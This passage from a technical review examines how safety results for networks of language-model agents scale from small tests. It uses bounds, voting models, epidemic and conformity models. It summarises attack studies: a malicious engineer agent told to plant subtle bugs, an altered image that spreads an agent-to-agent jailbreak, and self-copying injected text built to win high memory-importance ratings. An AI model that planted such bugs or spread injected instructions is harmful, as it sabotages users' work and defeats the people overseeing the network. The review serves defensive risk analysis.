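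Most of this evidence concerns exam questions and judgement tasks, and Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time. Rare safety failures may be more or less correlated than these errors. The evidence on attacks suggests substantial overlap. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that had broken the most robust model succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The models in these studies did not read each other's answers, and doing so could make their failures more correlated.

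### What a clean test rules out

If a small study finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that failure rate, n trials would still produce no failures 5% of the time.

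For 300 clean trials the limit is 0.99%. Putting it into the formula for independent failures gives an upper limit for a network of N agents:

P(at least one failure) ≤ 1 − 0.05^(N/n)

With n = 300, this limit is 4.9% for five agents and 99.3% for 500. So 300 clean trials are compatible with a large network that never fails and with one in which at least one agent fails almost every time. Bringing the limit for 500 agents below 5% would take about 29,000 clean trials.

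The trials must also be independent, and in agent tests they often aren't. Fifty runs with six agents give 300 observations of individual agents, but if agents in the same run always fail together, the study has only 50 independent trials and the upper limit is 5.8%. Repeating the same questions causes a similar problem. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable answers about nine chemicals, and they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. If all the answers had been correct, the upper limit would have been between 1.1% and 28%.

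*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for forecasting failures in deployment from a small test. The method estimates how likely each test query is to elicit the bad behaviour, rather than only counting failures. It then fits the upper tail of these probabilities and extends the fit to the number of queries expected in deployment. This works only if the test queries resemble those in deployment. In a large network, many of an agent's inputs are messages from other agents, and a small network may never produce messages like them.

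### A fixed number of attackers or a fixed share

Keeping the number of attackers constant, rather than their share, can change the result of a larger test. Suppose five agents vote on a question. One is an attacker who always votes for the wrong answer, and the four honest agents are each right 60% of the time, independently. The system succeeds only if more than half of all agents vote correctly.

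| Network | Attackers | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 1 (20%) | 52% |
| 500 agents, number held fixed | 1 (0.2%) | less than 0.001% |
| 500 agents, share held fixed | 100 (20%) | 86% |

Adding agents makes the system safer if the number of attackers stays fixed, but less safe if attackers remain 20% of the group. At that share, only 48% of all agents vote correctly on average. A small group often reaches a correct majority by chance, but a large one rarely does. Below an attacker share of one in six, where the average is exactly half, adding agents helps instead. If agents influence each other before voting, this reversal may happen at a different share, which this calculation can't determine.

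Most published tests of group size keep the number of attackers fixed, as NetSafe did with its single attacker. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), attack success fell slightly as a group with one malicious agent grew, and rose with the number of malicious agents when group size stayed the same. Both results fit the idea that attack success depends on the proportion of malicious agents. Berdoz and colleagues instead added one to four attackers to eight honest agents, which increased the number of attackers, their proportion and the group size at once.

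A fixed number of attackers does not always become harmless in a large network, however. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use an opinion model from social science in which an agent's next opinion is a weighted mix of its original opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours. The model fitted the beliefs that agents reported over ten rounds well (R² between 0.85 and 0.98). For one attacker who never changes its mind, its share of the group's final average opinion is

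complete graph: r = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N[1 − ψ(1 − w)])

hub of a star: r = 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

where w is the weight that each honest agent gives the attacker among its neighbours, and ψ is how far honest agents yield to others, from 0 to 1. Setting ψ to 0.8 gives the following shares. The last row extends the same model to several attackers who all push the same answer.

| Attackers | 6 agents | 600 agents |
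|---|---|---|
| One, complete graph, equal weight for every neighbour | 54% | 0.8% |
| One, complete graph, attacker keeps a weight of 0.2 | 54% | 45% |
| One, at the hub of a star | 83% | 80% |
| One sixth of all agents, complete graph, equal weights | 54% | 50% |

Abedini and colleagues recommend adding honest agents as a protection in every topology. According to their formulas, this helps a lot when agents weight everyone equally, but very little when the attacker is the hub or keeps the attention of the agents it influences. Their live tests had one attacker among four, six or eight agents, too few to show the difference. With six agents, attacks succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 33% in a complete graph and 24% from the edge of a star.

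Whether to assume a fixed number or a fixed share of compromised agents depends on how attackers get in. If each compromise takes separate work, such as stealing one agent's credentials, a fixed number is reasonable. If all agents run the same vulnerable model and read the same web page, the number of compromised agents grows with the network, and the share may be close to 100%.

### Errors along a chain

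The calculation for a chain assumed that later agents never repair earlier errors. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a chain of agents acting as a software team. A product manager, an architect and a project manager plan the work, and an engineer writes the code. In the attacked version, the engineer has instructions to insert subtle bugs. The longer version adds a reviewer and a "fixer" that can change the code. All the agents run on the same model and are tested on 164 short programming problems.

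The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models of the Qwen 3.5 family, with size in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Honest engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 59.1 | 61.6 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| 9 | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| 27 | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 |

Larger models were better at both carrying out the sabotage and undoing it. Adding two more agents to the 27-billion-parameter team raised its success rate from 43.9% to 97.0%, whereas the rate could only have fallen if success rates multiplied along the chain. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern with less complete repair. At 12 billion parameters, the attack lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points without the fixer and by 5 with it.

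A better formula needs two rates for each agent: the probability b that it spoils correct work, which includes false alarms that lead to harmful "repairs", and the probability c that it repairs wrong work. If eₖ is the probability that the work is wrong after agent k, then

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ(1 − c) + (1 − eₖ)b

With b = 1% and c = 0, the error probability reaches 99.3% after 500 agents. With c = 50%, it levels off at b/(b + c), or about 2%, and is already 1.9% after five agents. A test that measures only how often agents introduce errors would give the same result in both cases.

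The value of c also depends on the kind of error. With the malicious engineer, the 27-billion-parameter model's code was wrong on 92 problems, and the reviewer and fixer reduced this to five. With the honest engineer, the total was four with or without the reviewer and fixer. The fixer therefore caught nearly all the planted bugs but made no net improvement on the model's ordinary mistakes. Four problems is a small number, but we would expect this result if the engineer and fixer, which are copies of one model, share the same blind spots. Errors of this kind could remain however many more copies are added.

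McAllister and colleagues compromised only the engineer, not the agents that check its work. If a fifth of the agents in a long chain are malicious and their positions are random, the last agent is malicious in a fifth of such chains, and its work goes unchecked.

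## Predicting how fast a failure spreads in a larger network

A failure rate doesn't show how fast a failure spreads. If agents can pass a false claim or a hostile instruction to one another, anyone planning a larger network also needs to know whether the content will keep spreading and how many rounds the spread will take. Epidemic models estimate these from how easily an agent picks up the content and how soon it drops it, both of which can be measured in a small experiment.

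### Random pairs

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, applied such a model to agents that chat in pairs. In each round, a random draw sorts the N agents into N/2 pairs. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers, and content can pass only from asker to answerer. An agent counts as infected while it holds the content. Two constants describe the agents:

- β is the chance that an infected asker infects an uninfected answerer.
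- γ is the chance that an infected agent loses the content during a round.

Let c be the share of agents that are infected. In any one pair, the asker is infected with probability c and the answerer is uninfected with probability 1 − c, so the pair produces a new infection with probability βc(1 − c). There are N/2 pairs, so the infected share rises by βc(1 − c)/2 per round on average. Recovery lowers it by γc:

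c(t + 1) = c(t) + βc(t)[1 − c(t)]/2 − γc(t)

In a large population, random variation around this average becomes negligible. Treating time as continuous then gives

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is a mean-field model, in which every agent responds to the average state of the whole population and has no fixed neighbours. At the start, c is tiny and 1 − c is almost 1, so the infected share changes at a rate of β/2 − γ. It can therefore grow only if β is greater than 2γ, with the factor of 2 arising because an agent asks in only half of the rounds. Above this threshold, the share follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. At or below it, the share falls to zero from any starting point, so a defence that brings β down to 2γ or less would end the spread.

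Solving the equation for a single infected agent at the start gives the number of rounds until a share c is infected:

T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − cβ))]

The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in N adds the same number of rounds. The table applies the model to four kinds of agent. Its last column is the chance that the content dies out by luck while only a few agents have it. Above the threshold, this chance is γ(1 − β/2)/[(1 − γ)β/2].

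| β | γ | Long-run infected share | Rounds to half that share, 600 agents | Same, 60,000 agents | Chance of early extinction from one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 13 | 22 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 75% | 20 | 36 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 25% | 50 | 96 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0% | – | – | 100% |

Increasing the number of agents 100-fold less than doubles the time in each case. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubles the time at either size, and raising γ to 0.45 stops the spread. An error in the measured recovery rate can therefore distort a forecast more than an error in the size of the future network. With the third row's values, about two thirds of runs would die out, so a researcher who ran the test only once or twice could easily conclude, wrongly, that the content doesn't spread.

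### From 256 agents to a million

Gu and colleagues ran their agents on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had an album of ten pictures. In each conversation, the asker chose a picture from its album to discuss, and the answerer stored a copy. The researchers put one altered picture into a single album. The alteration made agents likely to choose this picture and, when discussing it, to produce a harmful sentence picked in advance.

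With β = 1, γ = 0 and 256 agents, the formula predicts that 90% are infected after

T = 2 × (ln 256 + ln 9) ≈ 15.5 rounds

In the experiments, it took 15 to 17 rounds for 90% of the agents to have produced the harmful sentence at least once. The model's c corresponds more closely to the share of agents producing it in the current round, which took 16 to 19 rounds to reach 90%. The model still agrees well with the experiments for one with no fitted parameters.

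Part of the remaining gap comes from treating time as continuous. Under the original round-by-round equation, the number of infected agents grows by at most 50% per round on average, whereas the continuous version allows 65%. Reaching 90% infection takes 17 rounds under the original equation and 15.5 under the continuous one. The difference grows with network size. Gu and colleagues write that infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, but the round-by-round equation gives 17.

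The largest run had one million agents and, to save computation, started with the picture in 1,024 albums, so about one agent in 1,000 was infected from the start. Almost all the agents were infected before round 32. A figure caption describes the run as starting from one randomly selected agent, but the timing fits 1,024 better. According to the round-by-round equation, 90% infection takes about 20 rounds from 1,024 infected agents and about 37 from one. The run therefore confirms most of the curve at a very large scale, but not its beginning, when an infection is most likely to die out by chance.

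The model predicted recovery less well. An album drops its oldest picture whenever a new one arrives, so a shorter album should mean faster recovery. Cutting the albums from ten pictures to two increased the time until 90% of agents were producing the harmful sentence from about 17 or 18 rounds to 23 or 24. An agent receives a picture in half of the rounds, so a two-picture album takes about four rounds to lose the altered one. This suggests a γ of about 0.25, and with β = 1 the infected share should level off at 50%, but it passed 90%. This is probably because most of the pictures that arrive are copies of the altered one once most agents are infected. Recovery then becomes rarer as the infection spreads, so using a γ measured early on predicts far too low a final share.

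An agent can also hold harmful content without acting on it. When the researchers altered the picture less, some runs stalled or the share of agents producing the harmful sentence suddenly dropped. The picture still passed readily between agents, but those holding it no longer repeated the sentence exactly. A test that records only harmful outputs would count these agents as recovered.

Gu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023. Nearly all agents were also infected in a population with half of each. No one appears to have published a repeat of the attack on newer models. Later papers focus on defences. *Cowpox* (2025) aims to break the mechanism of infection, and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that an earlier approach suppressed the symptoms without real recovery. The evidence on newer models concerns text and false claims instead.

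### Text that copies itself

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied instructions that get an agent to repeat them to other agents. They simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent had its own memory and retrieved three entries at a time based on relevance, recency and importance. A language model rated the importance.

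The last column of the table gives log₂(N ln N), roughly the number of turns needed to infect every agent if each agent has a partner every turn and every meeting with an infected agent transmits the text. Either partner can infect the other here, so the number of infected agents can double each turn.

| Agents | Turns to full infection | Turns divided by number of agents | Turns if every meeting transmits |
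|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 47% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 31.5% | 5.9 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 23.3% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 24.2% | 7.2 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 21.4% | 7.6 |

The percentages generally fall as the population grows, as they would for any process whose duration grows with the logarithm of N. Lee and Tiwari take the fall as a sign that infection becomes more efficient in larger populations. Measured in turns, however, the larger populations took longer, and the two largest took 35% to 40% longer than the formula predicts. A forecast based on the three smallest populations would have been about three turns too short for 50 agents. Five population sizes are too few to tell whether the extra delay was due to chance or to less reliable transmission.

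Whether the text spread depended on the memory system. Lee and Tiwari had designed the text to attract a high importance rating, and GPT-4o gave it 10 out of 10. Without this feature, the rating was 1.9, other memories displaced the text, and the infection died out after three turns. The agents ran on the same model and met in the same way in both cases. The main difference was how long an agent kept using the text, which determines the recovery rate γ in the epidemic model. A recovery rate measured with one memory system therefore can't be assumed for another, even if the agents run on the same model.

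In separate tests on fixed chains of agents, the attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5. When the attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored it, while GPT-3.5 had more often garbled the text or taken no action. A model that is better at following and copying instructions can therefore have a higher β even if it recognises more attacks.

### Fixed links and the largest eigenvalue

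With random pairing, each agent meets one partner per round, however many agents there are. Adding agents changes how long a failure takes to spread, but whether it spreads depends only on β and γ. In most agent systems, however, an agent hears from the same neighbours every round, and some agents have many more neighbours than others.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this case by giving each agent its own probability of holding a particular false claim. If sᵢ(t) is this probability for agent i in round t, then

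sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − γ)sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The last bracket is the chance that at least one of these neighbours passes on the claim, if each makes one independent attempt per round. Here β is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

While the claim is still rare, the last bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The equations for all the agents can then be written together as

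s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − γ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix and A is the link matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. Repeated multiplication by A eventually makes the numbers grow by a constant factor per step. This factor is λ, the largest eigenvalue of A. The claim therefore grows by a factor of 1 − γ + βλ per round, which is greater than 1 if

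β/γ > 1/λ

The right-hand side is the network's spread threshold. A star network illustrates where λ comes from. Suppose the hub has n leaves and holds one copy of the claim. In one round it passes a copy to each leaf, and in the next each leaf passes one back, so the hub then has n copies. This is growth by a factor of n over two rounds, or √n per round, so λ = √n.

Take agents with an infection-to-recovery ratio β/γ of 0.3. A star with five leaves has a threshold of 1/√5, or 0.45, so the claim dies out. A star with 100 leaves has a threshold of 0.10, so the claim keeps spreading, although the agents are identical. In a cycle, λ is 2 and the threshold 0.5 at any size, so the same agents would be below it with six members or 600. These are the thresholds for the five basic graphs when links work in both directions:

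| Topology | λ, 6 agents | Threshold, 6 agents | λ, 600 agents | Threshold, 600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.8 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Cycle | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Tree | 1.9 | 0.53 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Star | 2.2 | 0.45 | 24.5 | 0.04 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 0.20 | 599 | 0.002 |

With six agents, the chain, cycle, tree and star have similar thresholds, so a small test could easily find that they behave alike. With 600 agents, the star's threshold is about a twelfth of the cycle's. Extrapolation depends on how the number of links per agent grows with the network. If every agent has 16 links, λ is 16 whether the network has 32 agents or 600.

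The threshold predicts whether content can sustain itself by circulating, which is different from how far it travels. In one-way pipelines of four agents, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim planted with the first agent ended up in 100% of agents in one framework and 89% in another. By the formula, the claim should not have spread, because nothing returns to an earlier agent in a one-way chain and the eigenvalue λ is therefore zero at any length. For a pipeline, the chance that a claim passes each step is a better guide than λ.

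How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In two star-shaped frameworks with four agents each, a claim planted at the hub reached every agent, while a claim planted at a leaf produced infection rates of 16% and 10%. The eigenvalue is the same in both cases, so a forecast for a large star also needs an assumed entry point.

### Links that share a limited budget

The star's falling threshold depends on the hub reading the 100th leaf as attentively as the first. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, examine a related assumption about senders. They compare two rules for what happens when an agent gains another link:

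- Under fixed exposure per link, each link carries the same influence as before, and the sender's total influence grows. More links then make spreading easier.
- Under a fixed sender budget, the sender divides the same total influence among more recipients. If agents are equally susceptible, the threshold then doesn't depend on the topology at all.

An AI agent's reading capacity is limited, because everything it reads has to fit into its context window and compete for its attention, though its sending capacity may hardly be, since it can easily copy one message to 600 others. The same mathematics applies if each agent divides a fixed amount of attention equally among the agents it reads. In the star, the hub would give each of its n leaves 1/n of its attention, so the n copies coming back would have the combined effect of one. The largest eigenvalue of the weighted link matrix would be 1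 at every size, so the star with 100 leaves would be no closer to its threshold than the one with five. One of the most useful things a small study can measure is therefore whether each correspondent's influence weakens as an agent gains more of them.

Niu and colleagues also point out that having few links limits how much agents can improve their accuracy by majority vote. In their example, an agent that starts out right 65% of the time needs 16 neighbours, each independently right just as often, to reach 90% accuracy this way. If agents adopt errors too readily, no network can both reach 90% and stay below the spread threshold. The calculation overstates the benefit of voting, because real agents' errors are correlated.

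### What happens above the threshold

On a finite network above the threshold, content that becomes established is likely to persist for a long time, but not forever. As long as every agent can recover, eventually all of them will be free of the content at the same time, and none will be left to pass it on. In a large network far above the threshold, this could take much longer than the system will be in use. If γ = 0, agents never drop the content, so it stays permanently.

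A small network doesn't change its behaviour abruptly at the threshold either. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents, 500 times for each setting, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents came to assert the false claim. The reproduction number is the average number of agents that one infected agent goes on to infect while nearly everyone else is uninfected. A value of 1 corresponds to the threshold. These are four of their results under fixed exposure per link:

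| Links per agent | Reproduction number | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

Even at 2.40, more than 40% of runs ended without an outbreak, while at 0.64 one run in 22 still had an outbreak. A few runs with a small live network are therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on. Estimating β and γ from individual exchanges makes better use of the same data, because every message counts as an observation.

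### One exposure or several

The models so far treat every exposure as an independent chance of infection, which network scientists call simple contagion. If β is 0.3, an agent with one infected neighbour has a 30% chance of becoming infected in a round. The chance rises to 51% with two infected neighbours and 66% with three. This model suits a hostile instruction that takes effect the first time an agent obeys it.

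An agent may need to see a false claim from several neighbours before it adopts the claim, a pattern known as complex contagion. If one neighbour asserts the claim and four deny it, the agent may well keep its own answer and change it only when enough neighbours assert the claim. Adding links can then slow the spread rather than speed it up.

Suppose agents adopt a claim once at least 40% of their neighbours assert it, and a network of 600 agents contains one attacker that always asserts it. If the network is a cycle, the attacker is one of two neighbours, or 50%, for the agents on either side, so both adopt the claim. Their other neighbours then do the same, and after 300 rounds everyone has it. In a complete graph, the attacker is one of 599 neighbours, or 0.17%, so nobody adopts it. Content that every agent adopts after one exposure, called a simple contagion, also takes 300 rounds to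 spread through the cycle, but only one round in the complete graph. Adding links therefore makes the simple contagion spread 300 times faster, but it stops the claim with the 40% threshold, a complex contagion, because nearly all the new links lead to agents that don't hold the claim.

If agents need a fixed number of infected neighbours instead of a fixed share, extra links to uninfected agents no longer make adoption harder, but the arrangement of links matters. Suppose each agent in a ring is linked to the two nearest agents on each side, and two adjacent agents hold a claim that spreads only to agents with two infected neighbours. The next agent along is linked to both, so it adopts the claim, and the claim spreads all the way round in the same way. If the links went to random agents instead, hardly anyone would be linked to both of the original two, and the claim usually wouldn't spread.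 The random links would speed up a simple contagion, which needs only one infected neighbour, because they make paths shorter.

In NetSafe, accuracy fell as attackers wrote a larger share of what each honest agent read, which fits the share-based version better than simple contagion. For claims of this kind, the eigenvalue threshold could rank large networks in the wrong order. A researcher can check by showing an agent a fixed number of messages, varying how many contain the false claim, and comparing the adoption rates with simple contagion's prediction of 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ, where k is the number of infected neighbours and β is the chance that each one passes on the claim.

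### Live tests of the 2026 models

The epidemic models of 2026 include more detail than *Agent Smith*, but their authors have tested them on far fewer live agents.

| Study | Content | Live agents per network |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | altered picture | 256; 1,024; one million |
| Lee and Tiwari | self-copying text | 10 to 50 in the town |
| Jamshidi | unsupported claims | 3 to 12 |
| Niu and colleagues | false claims | 6 |
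| Xie and colleagues | codeword, false claims | 3 to 5 |

Xie and colleagues fitted their equation to networks of five agents that passed on a meaningless codeword, with five rounds and 20 trials per topology. The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely. For extrapolation, though, β should be a property of the agents and stay the same when the topology changes, and it didn't:

| Topology | Messages an agent reads per round, on average | Fitted β | Fitted γ | Agents reached |
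|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Star | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Complete graph | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The more messages an agent read, the less effect each one had. Agents may have divided their attention among the messages, or responded to the share of messages containing the codeword; either could explain this pattern. The fitting method could also account for part of it, because it assumes that all five agents are equally likely to have the codeword at the start, when only one had it. Whatever the cause, putting the chain's β into the formula for a complete graph of 600 agents would greatly overstate the risk per link.

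The recovery rates are even less certain. Over five rounds, an infected agent would lose the codeword about 2% of the time if γ is 0.005 and 12% of the time if γ is 0.025. These results look almost the same, but the infection-to-recovery ratio differs by a factor of five. Xie and colleagues warn that the ratio is unreliable when γ is close to zero, and they describe their criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

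Niu and colleagues tested six grok-4.3 agents on 36 invented true-or-false-style tasks. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability and saw false reports labelled as 80% reliable. The false claim passed directly from its starting agent to an average of 0.67 neighbours in a cycle, 1.33 when every agent had four links, and 1.67 in a complete graph. In all three networks, exactly a third of the exposed neighbours adopted it. This is weak evidence for a constant β, because in all 420 decisions the model trusted whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Only the two agents whose private sources were below 80% could adopt the claim. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it does not show how often grok-4.3 would believe a false report without reliability labels.

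In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents in the cycle and 33% in both denser graphs. Niu and colleagues call this a plateau. But only two agents could adopt the claim, so 33% was the highest average the design allowed, and the plateau is not evidence about larger networks.

Jamshidi's is the only one of these three studies that varied the number of live agents. Without a defence, the estimated reproduction number was 0.89 with three agents, 1.08 with six, 1.19 with nine and 1.31 with 12. The share of claims that were hallucinated rose from 9.4% to 15.7%. With six agents, the reproduction number also varied by model. It was 1.22 when all six ran on GPT-5.3, 1.01 with Qwen3.8-Max and 0.92 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Replacing the model could therefore move a network across the threshold of 1 about as easily as adding or removing a few agents.

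There are two reasons to be cautious about these estimates. First, a reproduction number should depend on the agents and their links, not on how long the experiment runs. In Jamshidi's experiments it rose from 0.78 after one round to 1.08 after five and 1.32 after ten, so doubling the number of rounds had the same effect as doubling the number of agents. Second, the paper gives two very different values, 0.34 and 0.04, for a network without an attack.

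Even if the four values are exact, they are a poor basis for predicting the reproduction number at 600 agents, because two different growth assumptions fit the measurements between three and 12 agents reasonably well. The reproduction number rose by 0.23 from six agents to 12. If it rises by 0.23 with each further doubling, it reaches about 2.6 at 600 agents, but if it keeps rising at the same average rate per added agent, it reaches about 24.

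## Checking whether group size changes the outcome

A forecast of how fast a claim spreads assumes that a large network ends up in the same state as a small one, but the two may differ even if every agent is identical and responds to its peers in the same way at every size. Chance can lead a small group to almost any outcome because each agent makes up a larger share of it, while a large group follows the average tendency of its agents.

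How adding agents changes the result depends on where the group starts. It makes the outcome more predictable if the group starts undecided, but it can make recovery from a bad start less likely, because a group relies partly on chance to break away from its majority.

### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines the undecided start with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each step, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent starts with an empty memory and remembers only its last five meetings. The instructions explain the scoring but don't mention a population, so the agents aren't told to seek a word for the whole group to share. A run ends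 when at least 98% of the last 3N meetings were matches.

Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) played the game using eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", from a benchmark of social stereotypes. All the agents in a population used the same model. Populations ranged from two to a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.

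The large populations consisted of simulated agents rather than live language models. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so Flint and colleagues measured each model's word probabilities once for every state. The simulated agents then drew their words from these stored probabilities. In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) also report that live runs for three combinations of model and word pair gave similar results.

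Groups of 24 agents often differed from what a single agent would choose. Some strengthened the preference that a single agent shows with an empty memory, some developed a preference where single agents had none, and some settled on the word that single agents disfavoured. Which word a group settled on could also depend on the model. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference, yet groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

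### From three agents to thousands

Larger populations settled on the same word more reliably. The table shows this for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", where "African" was the favoured word. The last column comes from a rough calculation, which assumes that the agents' average tendency gives the favoured word a fixed advantage and that the effect of chance is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. The favoured word then wins with the probability that a standard normal variable is below a√N, where a measures the advantage and is set to 0.2.

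| Agents | Runs that settled on the favoured word | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

For this pair, a researcher could have predicted the result for 1,000 agents fairly well from tests with three and ten. The calculation also suggests why the group size needed for a certain outcome varies so much. An advantage ten times smaller takes 100 times as many agents to become decisive. Flint and colleagues found that two agents were enough for a certain outcome for Llama with "short" and "tall", while QwQ with "Black" and "White" still gave varying outcomes up to about 10,000 agents.

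In other cases, the results from small groups were misleading. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Tests with two to five agents would not have revealed this reversal, and extrapolating from them would have predicted growing certainty about "straight".

The reversal is possible because a single agent's preference only shows how it behaves with an empty memory. In a very small group, the first few choices soon fill everyone's memory, so initial preferences largely decide the outcome. In a larger group, most agents first collect a mixture of matches and mismatches, and their responses to these mixed memories begin to matter. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with a mean-field equation:

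dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The equation shows whether a population that agrees on a word returns to it after a small disturbance. For Llama, small departures from agreement on "straight" grow, while those from agreement on "gay" shrink. We therefore can't expect a large Llama population to keep agreeing on "straight", whatever a single agent prefers.

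Larger groups don't always agree more reliably. When choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", large Llama populations often failed to settle on one word, although smaller ones did. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable in the mean-field equation, so a large population remains mixed. A test on a small population would have shown a consensus that the large one doesn't reach.

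### How strongly agents follow a majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that start with a majority already in place, unlike the naming game, where every agent starts with an empty memory. The study used nine models, 100 pairs of opposing opinions and, in most experiments, 50 live agents. In each step, one randomly selected agent reads a list of every other agent's current opinion and replies with the opinion it supports. The agent has no memory of earlier steps and doesn't see its own previous opinion. The order of the list and the agents' names change every time.

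For one pair of opinions, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with nearly everyone supporting it and others returned to self-identification. When 90% started with it, nearly all runs stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when a large majority started with fossil fuels.

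De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when its majority supports the opinion that the same group would reject if it started evenly split. The term doesn't imply that the opinion is harmful or that people would object to it, and their 100 pairs of opinions include harmless ones such as pizza and pasta.

To explain when such a majority persists, they measured how an agent responds to different majorities. Let m be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by N, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports A. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chooses A closely followed one formula:

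P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The majority force β, which is unrelated to the infection probability β in the epidemic models, determines how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, agents choose at random, and if it is large, even a small majority persuades nearly all of them. The bias h is positive if agents lean towards A and negative if they lean towards B. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h.

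For example, suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. If 80% of its peers support A, it chooses A 94% of the time, but if 80% support B, it chooses A only 12% of the time. So an agent that leans mildly towards A when tested with an even split can usually support B when most of its peers do.

### The boundary of the misaligned region

If every agent chooses A with probability P(m), the average opinion after an update is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). In a large group, a steady state is therefore a value of m that reproduces itself:

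m = tanh(β(m + h))

The left side of this equation is a straight line when plotted against m, and the right side is an S-shaped curve. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once and the group has a single steady state. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is weak, they cross three times. The outer two crossings are stable majorities, one for A and one for B. The middle crossing is unstable, so a group on one side of it drifts towards A and a group on the other side towards B.

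Now suppose that h is positive, so agents lean towards A, and let it increase. The stable majority for B and the unstable crossing move closer together until they merge and disappear. At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the line, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β[1 − tanh²(β(m + h))], and since tanh(β(m + h)) equals m at a crossing, the condition is

β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β)

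Rearranging the steady-state equation gives h = (1/β)artanh(m) − m. Inserting this value of m then gives the bias at which the misaligned majority disappears:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. With a weaker bias, a large group that starts with enough support for B keeps favoring B. With a stronger bias, it returns to A from any start. A bias of 0.27 is substantial, since an agent with this bias still chooses A half the time when 63% of its peers support B.

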